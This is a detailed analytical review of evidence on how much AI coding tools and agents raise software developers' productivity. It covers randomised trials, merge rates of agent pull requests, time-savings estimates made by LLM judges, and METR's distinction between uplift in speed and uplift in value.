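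Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, show how large this distortion can be. They combined 14 productivity studies published from 2022 to 2025, using Hedges' g, the difference between the average results with and without AI divided by the standard deviation. The effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero. If a comparison finds that novices in a laboratory gain about 0.7 more than experts in open source, the gap may therefore come entirely from the setting. Participants' experience made no significant difference to the effect, although 16 estimates are too few to rule out a difference.

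Comparing tasks or people within one study keeps the tool, the measure and usually the setting the same. But researchers can't randomly assign how complex a task is, and complex tasks may also be longer or involve older code, so a difference in gains may not be due to complexity itself.

### Can developers tell where AI will help?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) split the tasks in METR's late-2025 trial by how much time developers had forecast AI would save, and estimated an effect for each developer.

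| Group | Estimated speedup (reduction in time with AI) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 6% |
| Tasks with a forecast saving of less than 60 minutes | 5% |
| Tasks with a forecast saving of at least 60 minutes | 12% |
| Developer with the highest estimate | 25% |

The gap between 5% and 12% suggests that developers have some ability to pick suitable tasks, but their forecasts were far too optimistic. A developer who expects AI to cut a two-hour task to one hour is predicting a 50% saving, and even a ten-hour task needs a 10% saving to reach the 60-minute threshold. These forecasts are therefore more useful for choosing tasks than for calculating savings.

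The gap may also arise because AI helped more with long tasks. Nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute task, so the threshold selects long tasks as well as promising ones.

These subgroup estimates are very noisy. TFD reports no confidence intervals, but METR's interval for the 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide. A subgroup with a quarter as many tasks would have an interval about twice as wide, and the gap between the two groups of tasks is only 7 points. TFD also chose the 60-minute threshold after some experimentation, because higher thresholds tended to produce larger differences. Choosing a threshold this way makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is.

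The 25% is even less certain because it is the highest of 57 estimates, each based on about 14 tasks on average. If AI saved every developer exactly 7% and chance typically moved each raw estimate by 10 points, the highest would still be around 30%. TFD's model reduces this exaggeration by pulling individual estimates towards the average, but we can't tell how much remains.

If developers do recognise the tasks where AI helps most, the tasks they held back from METR's trial were probably among the best for AI. TFD tried to allow for this by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as in the best cases in the data. This gave a speedup of 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, so the 20% is hypothetical, not an estimate for the missing tasks.

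### Task complexity

A routine task resembles many examples in a model's training data and needs little explanation. For the clinic, adding a phone number to a form is routine. Deciding what happens when two patients pick the same appointment slot is complex, because the developer has to think through several cases and check that the LLM handled them all.

Developers widely report this difference. Houck, Lowdermilk and colleagues (2025), in *The SPACE of AI*, combined a survey with interviews and observation, and found that developers saw the greatest benefit in routine work. According to Engineering Enablement, the survey had 530 responses, mostly from Microsoft, and developers said that AI struggled with complex or novel problems. In a thesis at Ankara University, Shabib found that 54 users of AI tools at one software company rated AI highest for repetitive work and unit tests, and saw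 little benefit for decisions about software architecture.

Measured evidence is scarcer. In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) presented a Stanford study of companies' code histories that divides work by complexity and project maturity. Productivity rose most for simple work on new projects, by 35 to 40% according to the consultancy INNOQ (2026). It rose by 0 to 10% for complex work on existing code, a figure described in the talk's summary as only indicative.

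*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2025) covers 37 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024, mostly of completion and chat tools. (*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* gives the number as 39.) Automating trivial and repetitive work was among the most frequently reported benefits. However, 30 of the 33 empirical studies used self-reports, and only one of the 37 was a field experiment.

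One laboratory experiment in the review compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, on three types of task. The 23 participants who used ChatGPT wrote better code for algorithms and for tasks that used a software library, but the 21 who used Stack Overflow did better at debugging. This may be because classic algorithms appear in many textbooks, while a bug depends on the particular program. The two groups took about the same time. Because both groups had help, the experiment doesn't show how much either tool adds to working unaided.

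Coding agents can now finish much longer tasks by themselves, which has probably raised the level of difficulty at which AI stops being useful. They have also made some time comparisons meaningless, because a developer who could not have done a task without AI has no earlier time to compare with. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9% described work they could not have done before.

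### Which agent changes do projects merge?

Coding agents have opened thousands of public pull requests, which researchers can sort by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 7,156 pull requests that agents such as Devin, Codex and Claude Code opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The table shows how many the projects merged.

| Type of change | Merged |
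|---|---|
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Automated build and test settings (CI) | 75.0% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that projects merged a larger share of documentation and build changes than of features and fixes. The two studies report different rates, however. Copilot's overall merge rate was 68% in Pinna's data and 45% in the other study. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests that had a review or comment from someone other than the creator, and selection rules like this can easily change the rate.

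The differences between tasks also depend on the agent. Projects merged more than 79% of documentation changes from every agent, but the share of bug fixes they merged ranged from 45.6% for Devin to 83.0% for Codex. The usual gap between documentation and bug fixes was therefore small for Codex. A weakness at one type of task in 2025 may have been specific to certain agents, and better agents may no longer have it.

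Merge rates don't measure time saved, and maintainers may be less strict about documentation than about features.

Whether an agent's change gets merged can depend more on the project than on the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 941 performance fixes by agents. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, and those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fix made as much difference. Pinna's comparison doesn't adjust for the repository, so part of the acceptance gap between documentation and performance work may be due to agents doing them in different repositories.

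### How easy the result is to check

When tests show quickly whether code works, an agent can correct its own mistakes and the developer can spend less time looking for them. Such tests should matter more for agents than for completion tools, which don't run the code they suggest. This explanation fits METR's finding that models did badly at designing new capability tests, where success is hard to judge.

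Merge rates only partly track whether a computer can check the work. Projects merged documentation far more often than tests, even though a computer can run tests in seconds and nobody can run documentation to see whether it is right. The time a person needs to check the work may matter more. A maintainer can read a paragraph of documentation in a minute, but may need longer to judge whether a passing test checks anything useful, or whether a performance improvement that works on one computer will also work under the load of real users.

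Nobody seems to have randomly varied how easy the results are to check for the same tasks, so the evidence for this cause remains indirect. This experiment would be simple to set up with agents. A company could write good tests beforehand for a random half of its tasks and record developers' total working time, including time spent writing the tests.

### Familiar code and old code

Developers who know the code already know where to make a change, so AI saves them less searching and reading. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down more on familiar kinds of task. But familiarity also helps developers notice when AI has misunderstood something, which might make it more useful to them. Agents can read a repository and its instruction files themselves, so developers have less to explain than they did with chat tools. No trial has yet measured whether this helps newcomers to a codebase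 more than its long-standing maintainers.

Large and old codebases should be harder for an LLM because they contain more to read and more unwritten rules. The Stanford results support this, although they combine project age with task complexity. METR's late-2025 data don't support it. The estimated time saving was larger for developers who returned from the first trial, which used large and mature projects, than for new recruits, whose projects included smaller and newer ones. This gives no sign of an advantage for new projects, but it doesn't prove that AI works better on old code, because both estimates are very uncertain and the developers differed as well as the projects.

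A project's age can even help if the project has accumulated good examples. *Vibe Coding* cites an experiment with models from 2024 in which 45.3% of LLM-written tests passed when the model had an existing test suite to imitate, compared with 7.5% when it did not.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used data from December 2024 to July 2025 to examine how long agents' pull requests waited until someone merged or closed them. About two-fifths of the variation in waiting time was between repositories, even after adjusting for the type and size of the change, the agent and several features of the repository. For example, if one project closes three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another closes three after 20, 40 and 80, most of the variation in these six times is between the projects.

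Adding the size and age of the codebase to the analysis explained less than 1% of the differences between repositories. Maintainers' habits are a more likely cause, though Russo could not identify a cause. In the wider dataset, over half of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for careful review. These figures are waiting times, not hours of work, so size and age might still affect how much effort AI saves.

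### Junior and senior developers

An LLM can give beginners knowledge that experienced colleagues already have, such as how to use a particular library. Experienced developers are better at describing what they want and at recognising bad code. The studies disagree about which advantage is larger, and the answer may depend on the tool.

A field experiment at the Chinese technology company Ant Group is the best-known evidence that beginners gain more. In *Generative AI and labour productivity*, Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024) studied 1,219 programmers in autumn 2023. The company had given its coding assistant CodeFuse to 335 of them in two departments, and the researchers matched them with similar programmers among the other 884. Output, measured in lines of code, rose by 55% relative to the matched group. The increase was 67% for programmers with up to one year of experience, but was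 not statistically significant for everyone else, classed as senior in the paper.

The result has several weaknesses. The company chose whole departments, not random individuals, and lines of code are a poor proxy for useful work. The lack of a significant effect for senior staff doesn't prove that they gained less than juniors, since the paper reports no test of the difference. The paper also seems to swap the two groups' labels when it describes the raw averages. It attributes the rise in output to the group without CodeFuse and the fall to the users, but the starting values suggest the reverse.

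Over eight weeks, programmers with more than five years' experience made roughly 450 requests to CodeFuse, compared with roughly 900 for those with less than two. All experience groups used 15 to 20% of its suggestions. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that senior staff gained less because they used the tool less, not because it was less useful to them. But senior staff may have asked only when they expected a good answer. If so, asking twice as often might have lowered their acceptance rate without saving them any more time.

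*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the three-company trial of code completion, also found higher adoption and larger gains among less experienced developers. As a randomised trial, it is stronger evidence than the Ant Group study. However, a large observational study in *Science* found that only experienced programmers became more productive, although they used AI for 27% of their code and less experienced ones for 37%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The study covered about 170,000 developers, according to Corvinus University of Budapest, and estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024.

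Agents may further favour experienced developers, because using them mostly involves giving instructions and reviewing results. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter RDEL, summarises a 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar of the Cursor editor's agent. An extra 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, whereas less experienced people had accepted more code from completion tools. LeadDev reports that, in the same study, experienced developers more often asked the agent to explain code or draw up a plan.

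| Evidence | Tool and period | Who did better | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Coding assistant, 2023 | Juniors | Lines of code |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Completion, models weaker than GPT-4 | Juniors | Pull requests |
| *Science* study | AI-written code up to the end of 2024 | Experienced developers | Estimated productivity |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent, 2025 | Experienced developers | Acceptance rate |

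The *Science* study found an advantage for experienced developers in data that end before agents were in everyday use, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of completion helping juniors more and agents helping experienced developers more. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove a larger gain, since experienced developers may give agents more suitable tasks. These studies are therefore not a good enough reason for a company to assign AI tools by seniority.

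### Skill with the tool

Developers have to learn which tasks to give an LLM, how to describe them and where to look for mistakes. With agents, they also have to divide up work and write down rules they used to keep in their heads. Many of the Microsoft developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* described doing this while they learned new skills from the AI.

Regular users report better results. In *The SPACE of AI*, people who used AI more often believed more strongly that it made them productive, and so did people whose teammates used it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), a review, reports that experienced users of Claude succeed substantially more often than newcomers. Practice may explain this, but people who get good results early on are also more likely to keep using a tool. According to Engineering Enablement, the *SPACE of AI* survey could not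 separate these explanations and included few infrequent users.

Measured evidence that developers gain more from AI with practice is weak. Participants in METR's first trial did not clearly improve over 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. In Google's trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, engineers who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hours of coding do not measure skill with AI.

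Developers whose organisations support AI use are slightly more confident in its effect on productivity. In *EngThrive*, Houck and colleagues report that this confidence is about 10% higher in teams that actively promote AI and 3% higher in teams that provide formal documentation. Promotion could raise people's opinion of a tool without making them better at using it. A company could test whether training works by randomly choosing which teams receive it first and comparing their working time on similar tasks.

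### Effects by type of task

Strength of evidence in this table refers to the comparison with other types of task, not to whether AI helps at all.

| Type of task | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Date and kind of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, repetitive code | Larger perceived gain than for complex work | Moderate: several studies agree, but most rely on self-report | Mainly completion and chat, up to 2025 |
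| Simple work on a new project | Larger measured gain, 35–40% | Weak to moderate: one observational study | AI coding tools up to 2025 |
| Complex work on existing code | Smaller measured gain, 0–10% | Weak: the same study, indicative figures | AI coding tools up to 2025 |
| Tasks forecast to save at least 60 minutes | Larger time saving, 12% against 5% | Weak: no intervals, threshold chosen afterwards | Agents and other tools, late 2025 |
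| Algorithms and use of libraries | Better code than with Stack Overflow, similar time | Weak: one experiment with 44 people | ChatGPT, before 2025 |
| Debugging and bug fixes | Worse results than with Stack Overflow; agents' fixes merged less often than documentation | Weak for quality, moderate for merging; no time comparison for agents | ChatGPT, before 2025; agents, December 2024 to July 2025 |
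| Documentation and chores | Merged most often | Moderate for merging, none for time | Agents, December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Refactoring | Merged slightly more often than features | Weak: no adjustment for repository | Agents, December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Tests | High perceived benefit, but merged less often than most other changes | Weak and conflicting | AI tools in an undated survey; agents, December 2024 to July 2025 |
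| Performance improvements | Merged least often, with large differences between repositories | Moderate for merging, none for time | Agents, December 2024 to July 2025 |

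## How much of the estimated time saving is a real gain?

Randomised trials of coding agents have become hard to run because many developers refuse to work without AI. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate, from records of finished work and without a control group, how long the work would have taken without AI. The speedups they estimate are much larger than the trials' results, and some developers appear to work more than ten times as fast. An employer would probably notice a far smaller gain, partly because the estimates are rough and partly because people do different work once AI makes it faster.

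### An LLM judge in place of a control group

An LLM judge reads a record of a finished task and estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed for it by hand. Researchers then divide this estimate by the time people really spent:

time savings factor = estimated hours without AI ÷ hours spent with AI

If a developer at the clinic spends two hours directing an agent that builds the rescheduling page, and the judge estimates that building it by hand would take ten hours, the factor is 5, or 80% less time.

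In February 2026, METR published a trial run of the method on 5,305 transcripts of work with the coding agent Claude Code. Seven members of its technical staff had produced them in January 2026. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent had done, but kept the code changes in full.
2. GPT-5 read the shortened transcript, worked out which requests had succeeded and estimated how long they would have taken an engineer who knew the project.
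3. For the time spent with AI, the researcher counted the 10-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. A window counted once, even if the person had written to several agents.
4. The researcher divided the estimated hours by the hours spent, for each person and day.

The judge had instructions to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

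The resulting factors ran from about 1.5 to about 13, allowing for day-to-day variation. The table shows the central estimate for each person.

| Person | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
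| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could work alone for an hour or more. People who ran more agents at once had higher time-saving factors. METR takes this as a sign that its own trials, in which participants did one task at a time, may have missed part of the benefit. But a sample of seven people is too small to establish that running more agents causes the higher factor, and the extra tasks may have been less important.

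The measured time spent with AI is also only approximate. Typing one short message adds ten minutes to it, while reading an agent's output for 20 minutes without typing adds nothing.

### How good are the judge's estimates?

METR compared the judge with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated the time for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was usually within a factor of 2 to 3 of the human figure, with a few larger misses. If a person estimated four hours for a task, the judge might therefore estimate anything from about 80 minutes to 12 hours.

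The correlation between the estimates from METR's judge and those from the humans was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the judge was good at telling long tasks from short ones. But doubling all of the judge's estimates would not change the correlation, and the judge did give longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases.

The human figures are also estimates, because nobody did the 34 tasks by hand. The check therefore shows only that the judge roughly agrees with people's opinions about how long the tasks would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, developers' forecasts had a correlation of only 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without AI. A better check would give the judge finished tasks from the no-AI half of a randomised trial, where the true time is known.

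With errors of this size, the method can distinguish a developer who works ten times as fast on some tasks from one who gains nothing, but it can't reliably distinguish a threefold speedup from a fourfold one. This makes it too imprecise for a firm to use to rank its developers.

### Reasons the factor is too high

METR regards the factor as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain was substantially lower. One reason is that transcripts contain only the work people chose to give the agent. Suppose a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code, which speeds up that work by a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which leaves half of a 40-hour week outside the transcripts.

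The judge's estimate is also based on a generic experienced engineer. Staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have finished it sooner than that engineer.

The judge tends to count a task as successful if the user gives up and closes the session without complaining. It evaluates each transcript separately, so it also misses failures that only become apparent when a later session repeats or undoes the work.

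Finally, people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Of the eight pull requests that one staff member examined, the equivalent of 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Person A's most extreme transcripts had time-saving factors above 100. The highest factor, 196, came from a transcript in which the user typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 knowledge graph tools. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes by hand, and few people would spend about 13 hours on that comparison themselves.

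At the end of a working day, METR also asked several of the seven how much Claude Code had sped up that day's tasks. All of their answers were below the judge-based estimate, and most were below its 90% interval. This is surprising because developers in the first trial had overestimated their gains.

The bound is "soft" because someone might gain even more from a chatbot on work that doesn't involve code, and Claude Code transcripts would not record that gain. METR considers this unlikely for the people in the study.

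### More than 24 hours of work in a day

In 2026, the research group Epoch AI adapted the method to public data, for which developers' working hours are unknown. It used the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers probably use agents heavily. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated the unassisted time for each of 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026, and Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates.

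The analysis then focused on 41 core contributors. It divided the hours for each pull request evenly among the days on which it had commits. For example, a 30-hour pull request with commits on three days adds ten hours to each day. A contributor-day is one person's total for one day. If that total exceeds 24 hours, no engineer could have done the work by hand that day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours (90% interval) |
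|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

The headline comparison is between 8% in the second quarter of 2026 and 2% a year earlier. The 2% is only two of 101 contributor-days, so "four times as many" is an unreliable measure of the growth. The increase since the second half of 2025 is better supported. The intervals are still too narrow, because they treat each day as independent even though the same 41 people supplied all of them.

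The three judges ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but disagreed about how many hours of work each one represented. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Errors of this size can change how many days pass a fixed threshold. If the judges' figures are twice the true ones, the 8.2% are days with at least 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can manage. Such an error would change the level in every quarter but could leave the upward trend intact, unless the code also changed. Agents may write longer code than people for the same function, and the judges might then have credited more hours as agents wrote more of the code.

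When Epoch AI gave its judges more reasoning and better tools on 20 pull requests, their estimates hardly changed. Epoch AI did not compare these estimates with human ones. METR's validation doesn't directly apply here because METR's judge read transcripts of the work, while Epoch AI's judges saw only the code changes and their descriptions.

Commit dates are another source of error. An engineer who works on something for a week and commits it all on Friday appears to have done a week's work in a day.

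Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on time saved. The judges had to estimate how long the exact code that the team merged would have taken to write without AI, but engineers without AI would have built less of it or found a simpler design.

### Claude's 26% of Anthropic's research work

Anthropic has used an LLM judge for a different purpose, to estimate how much of the work AI does. It estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

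The method assigns work to levels of automation, and Anthropic's own models do the rating. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, gives the results for the top three levels:

| Level | Claude's role | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | At least collaborates | Over 90% |
| AL4 | Leads | 26% |
| AL5 | Fully autonomous | 0% |

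Claude therefore collaborated without leading on roughly two-thirds of the work, and people still supervised everything it led.

A judge model from the same company may be too generous or too strict about what counts as leading, and outsiders can't yet tell. Park explains that they would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model to check the judge. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, which would at least let companies sort their usage logs into the same categories.

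Like the AI-written share of code, the 26% doesn't show whether Claude took over work that people used to do or added work that nobody did before.

### Three kinds of uplift

Economists have a related problem when they measure the cost of living, because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. When AI makes one kind of work cheaper, developers do more of it, which is called task substitution. In May 2026, METR used this comparison to distinguish three kinds of uplift:

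- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people can do the work they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they have chosen since.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth in total.

The first two are uplifts in speed. METR's example is a developer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes one hour, so the developer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The developer still spends four hours on each activity, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

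The old day's work took eight hours without AI. With AI it would take four hours for the documents and two for the pull requests:

uplift on old tasks = 8 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1.33, or +33%

The new day's work takes eight hours with AI. Without it, the four documents and eight pull requests would take twelve:

uplift on new tasks = (4 + 8) ÷ 8 = 1.5, or +50%

To calculate the uplift in value, one has to say what the work is worth. METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests. Under this formula, twice as much of both is worth twice as much, but pull requests without any documents are worth nothing:

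uplift in value = √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) = 5.66 ÷ 4 = 1.41, or +41%

The formula also explains why the developer keeps dividing the day equally. With *t* hours for documents and 8 − *t* for pull requests, value is proportional to √(*t* × (8 − *t*)), which is largest at *t* = 4 no matter how quick a pull request becomes.

### A fivefold speedup

The three figures are close together because the speedup is small. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour with or without AI. Someone who spends four hours on each activity produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

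- Old tasks: 8 ÷ (4 + 0.8) = 1.67, or +67%
- New tasks: (4 + 20) ÷ 8 = 3, or +200%
- Value: √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) = 2.24, or +124%

Someone who measured only the new work would conclude that the developer had become three times as productive, although the value of a day's work had a little more than doubled.

For any speedup *s* of the pull requests, the three uplifts in this example are 2*s* ÷ (*s* + 1), √*s* and (*s* + 1) ÷ 2:

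| Speedup of pull requests | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

The uplift on old tasks can never reach 2, because people spent half of the old day on documents that AI doesn't speed up, but the uplift on new tasks grows almost in proportion to the speedup. As agents improve, estimates based on what people do now will therefore get further from the value gained.

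The value column depends heavily on the square-root formula. If every pull request needed its own document, a developer with the twofold speedup would finish 5⅓ of each in a day, and all three uplifts would be 33%. If documents and pull requests were interchangeable, the developer would stop writing documents and finish 16 pull requests, which doubles the value. Logs don't record which of these formulas is most accurate for a particular team.

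### When does the ordering hold?

In METR's analysis, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks and no larger than uplift on new tasks. The first example shows why the lower bound holds. With AI, the developer could do the old mix of tasks in six hours instead of eight, which means producing a third more of everything in a full day. Any other mix the developer prefers must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%.

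The new output is worth at most 1.5 times the old. The new mix would take twelve hours without AI, so before AI the developer could have done two-thirds of it in eight hours. They chose to do four of each instead, so four of each must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new output.

This reasoning requires three assumptions:

1. Developers divide their time so as to get the most value from it.
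2. They know how much AI speeds up each kind of task.
3. Value grows in proportion when they do more of everything.

The second is doubtful, given how badly participants in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI. Suppose the developer in the first example wrongly believes that AI helps a lot with documents, and so spends seven hours on them and one on pull requests. The developer finishes seven documents and two pull requests, which would have taken nine hours by hand. Uplift on new tasks is 9 ÷ 8 − 1 = 12.5%, less than the 33% on old tasks. The value of the day falls from 4 to √14 = 3.74, even though AI made the developer faster at both mixes of work.

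METR gives other reasons why the ordering could fail. People may spend time on AI now to learn it for later, and employers find it hard to reward developers for value. The boundaries between tasks are also often arbitrary.

### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would have taken by hand. The knowledge graph comparison may be one. For the clinic, an example might be a live dashboard of appointment changes that would have taken a developer two weeks to build by hand and that the manager looks at only twice.

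If a developer makes sensible choices, a task that is worth doing with AI but not by hand is worth more than the time it takes with AI and less than the time it would take by hand. For the dashboard, that could be anything between an afternoon and two weeks of work, but an LLM judge counts the full two weeks.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example at the useful end of this range. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, which suggests that it had not considered the improvement worth four years of an engineer's time. But a firm can value the reduction in errors directly, without estimating how long the fixes would have taken a person.

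The next table applies several of these corrections to one invented working day, four hours of it with an agent.

| Correction | Equivalent hours by hand ÷ hours spent | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate for the work with the agent | 16 ÷ 4 | 4.0 |
| Include the four hours without AI | 20 ÷ 8 | 2.5 |
| The judge's 16 hours should have been 12 | 16 ÷ 8 | 2.0 |
| Half of those 12 hours was extra work, worth half as much per hour | 13 ÷ 8 | 1.6 |

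The developer still gains a lot, but a manager who estimated the gain by multiplying the payroll by 4 would greatly overestimate it. The last correction is the hardest to make because someone has to judge the value of the extra work.

Weighting time savings by people's old tasks can still overstate the gain. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude's chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people used it for around 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. This gives a gain of about 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. The weights came from a US catalogue of occupations, so they describe old work. METR objects that the fivefold speedup comes from the specific requests people sent to Claude. The catalogue's "writing reports" task may include many reports that Claude would hardly speed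 up, and people may have shifted towards the ones it does quickly. The 17% could then be too high even though the weights were right.

### METR's survey of speed and value

Researchers can ask people about value that logs don't record. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was academics and PhD students (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). Half regularly used Claude Code, and the average respondent had seven months' experience with coding agents.

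One question asked about speed. Three others asked about value in different ways:

- how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The median speed gain was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. The direction of this gap fits the theory, since people who have moved towards tasks that AI does quickly should report more speed than value. METR had expected an even larger gap. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, which is a speed uplift of 3.9,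 even if the website adds almost nothing to the research.

Respondents also estimated their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. All three figures come from the same people's memories and forecasts, so the upward trend may partly reflect a general belief that AI is improving.

The sample limits how far the results generalize. METR found most participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. About 70% of participants were paid. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers. This barely affected most results, but the median speed gain was sensitive to the cutoff for exclusion.

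The answers themselves may also be too high. METR's staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They knew that people in the first trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and may have corrected their answers for this. METR leans weakly towards that explanation, though its staff may instead have corrected too far or had different work.

The researchers looked closely at seven people who had answered at least 10x to two or more value questions. They could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others gave descriptions that didn't match what the researchers knew agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but probably gained more in quantity than in value.

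Respondents' answers didn't fully match one another either. Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that one month without AI would have produced half the value. METR designed the two questions to match in this way, but found a noticeable discrepancy between the answers. The typical respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which looks consistent with a large benefit. But METR considers this weak evidence, since employees don't receive most of the value they create and nobody had to pay.

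The survey's most useful result is that the same people gave a median of 3x when asked about speed but at most 2x when asked about value. A firm that asks only about speed will therefore probably overestimate what it gains. METR recommends defining value carefully and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

### From staff estimates to Anthropic's pace

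Anthropic reports larger gains. In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, which looks like an attempt to measure uplift on old tasks. If it succeeded, the ordering would imply an uplift in value of at least 4x, twice the highest median in METR's survey. Anthropic's researchers may really gain more than other people. But the question may not have isolated old tasks, because someone can stay on the same project and still switch to the parts that AI does quickly, as in the catalogue of occupations. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

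Anthropic's code output gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, such an increase would mean that a researcher's total output had more than doubled under standard economic models. METR's square-root example gives a similar answer, since eight times as many pull requests in the same hours would raise value by √8, or 2.8 times. Both results depend on the assumption that the lines are as good and as concise as before. If half of them were padding, the square-root formula would give √4, or 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

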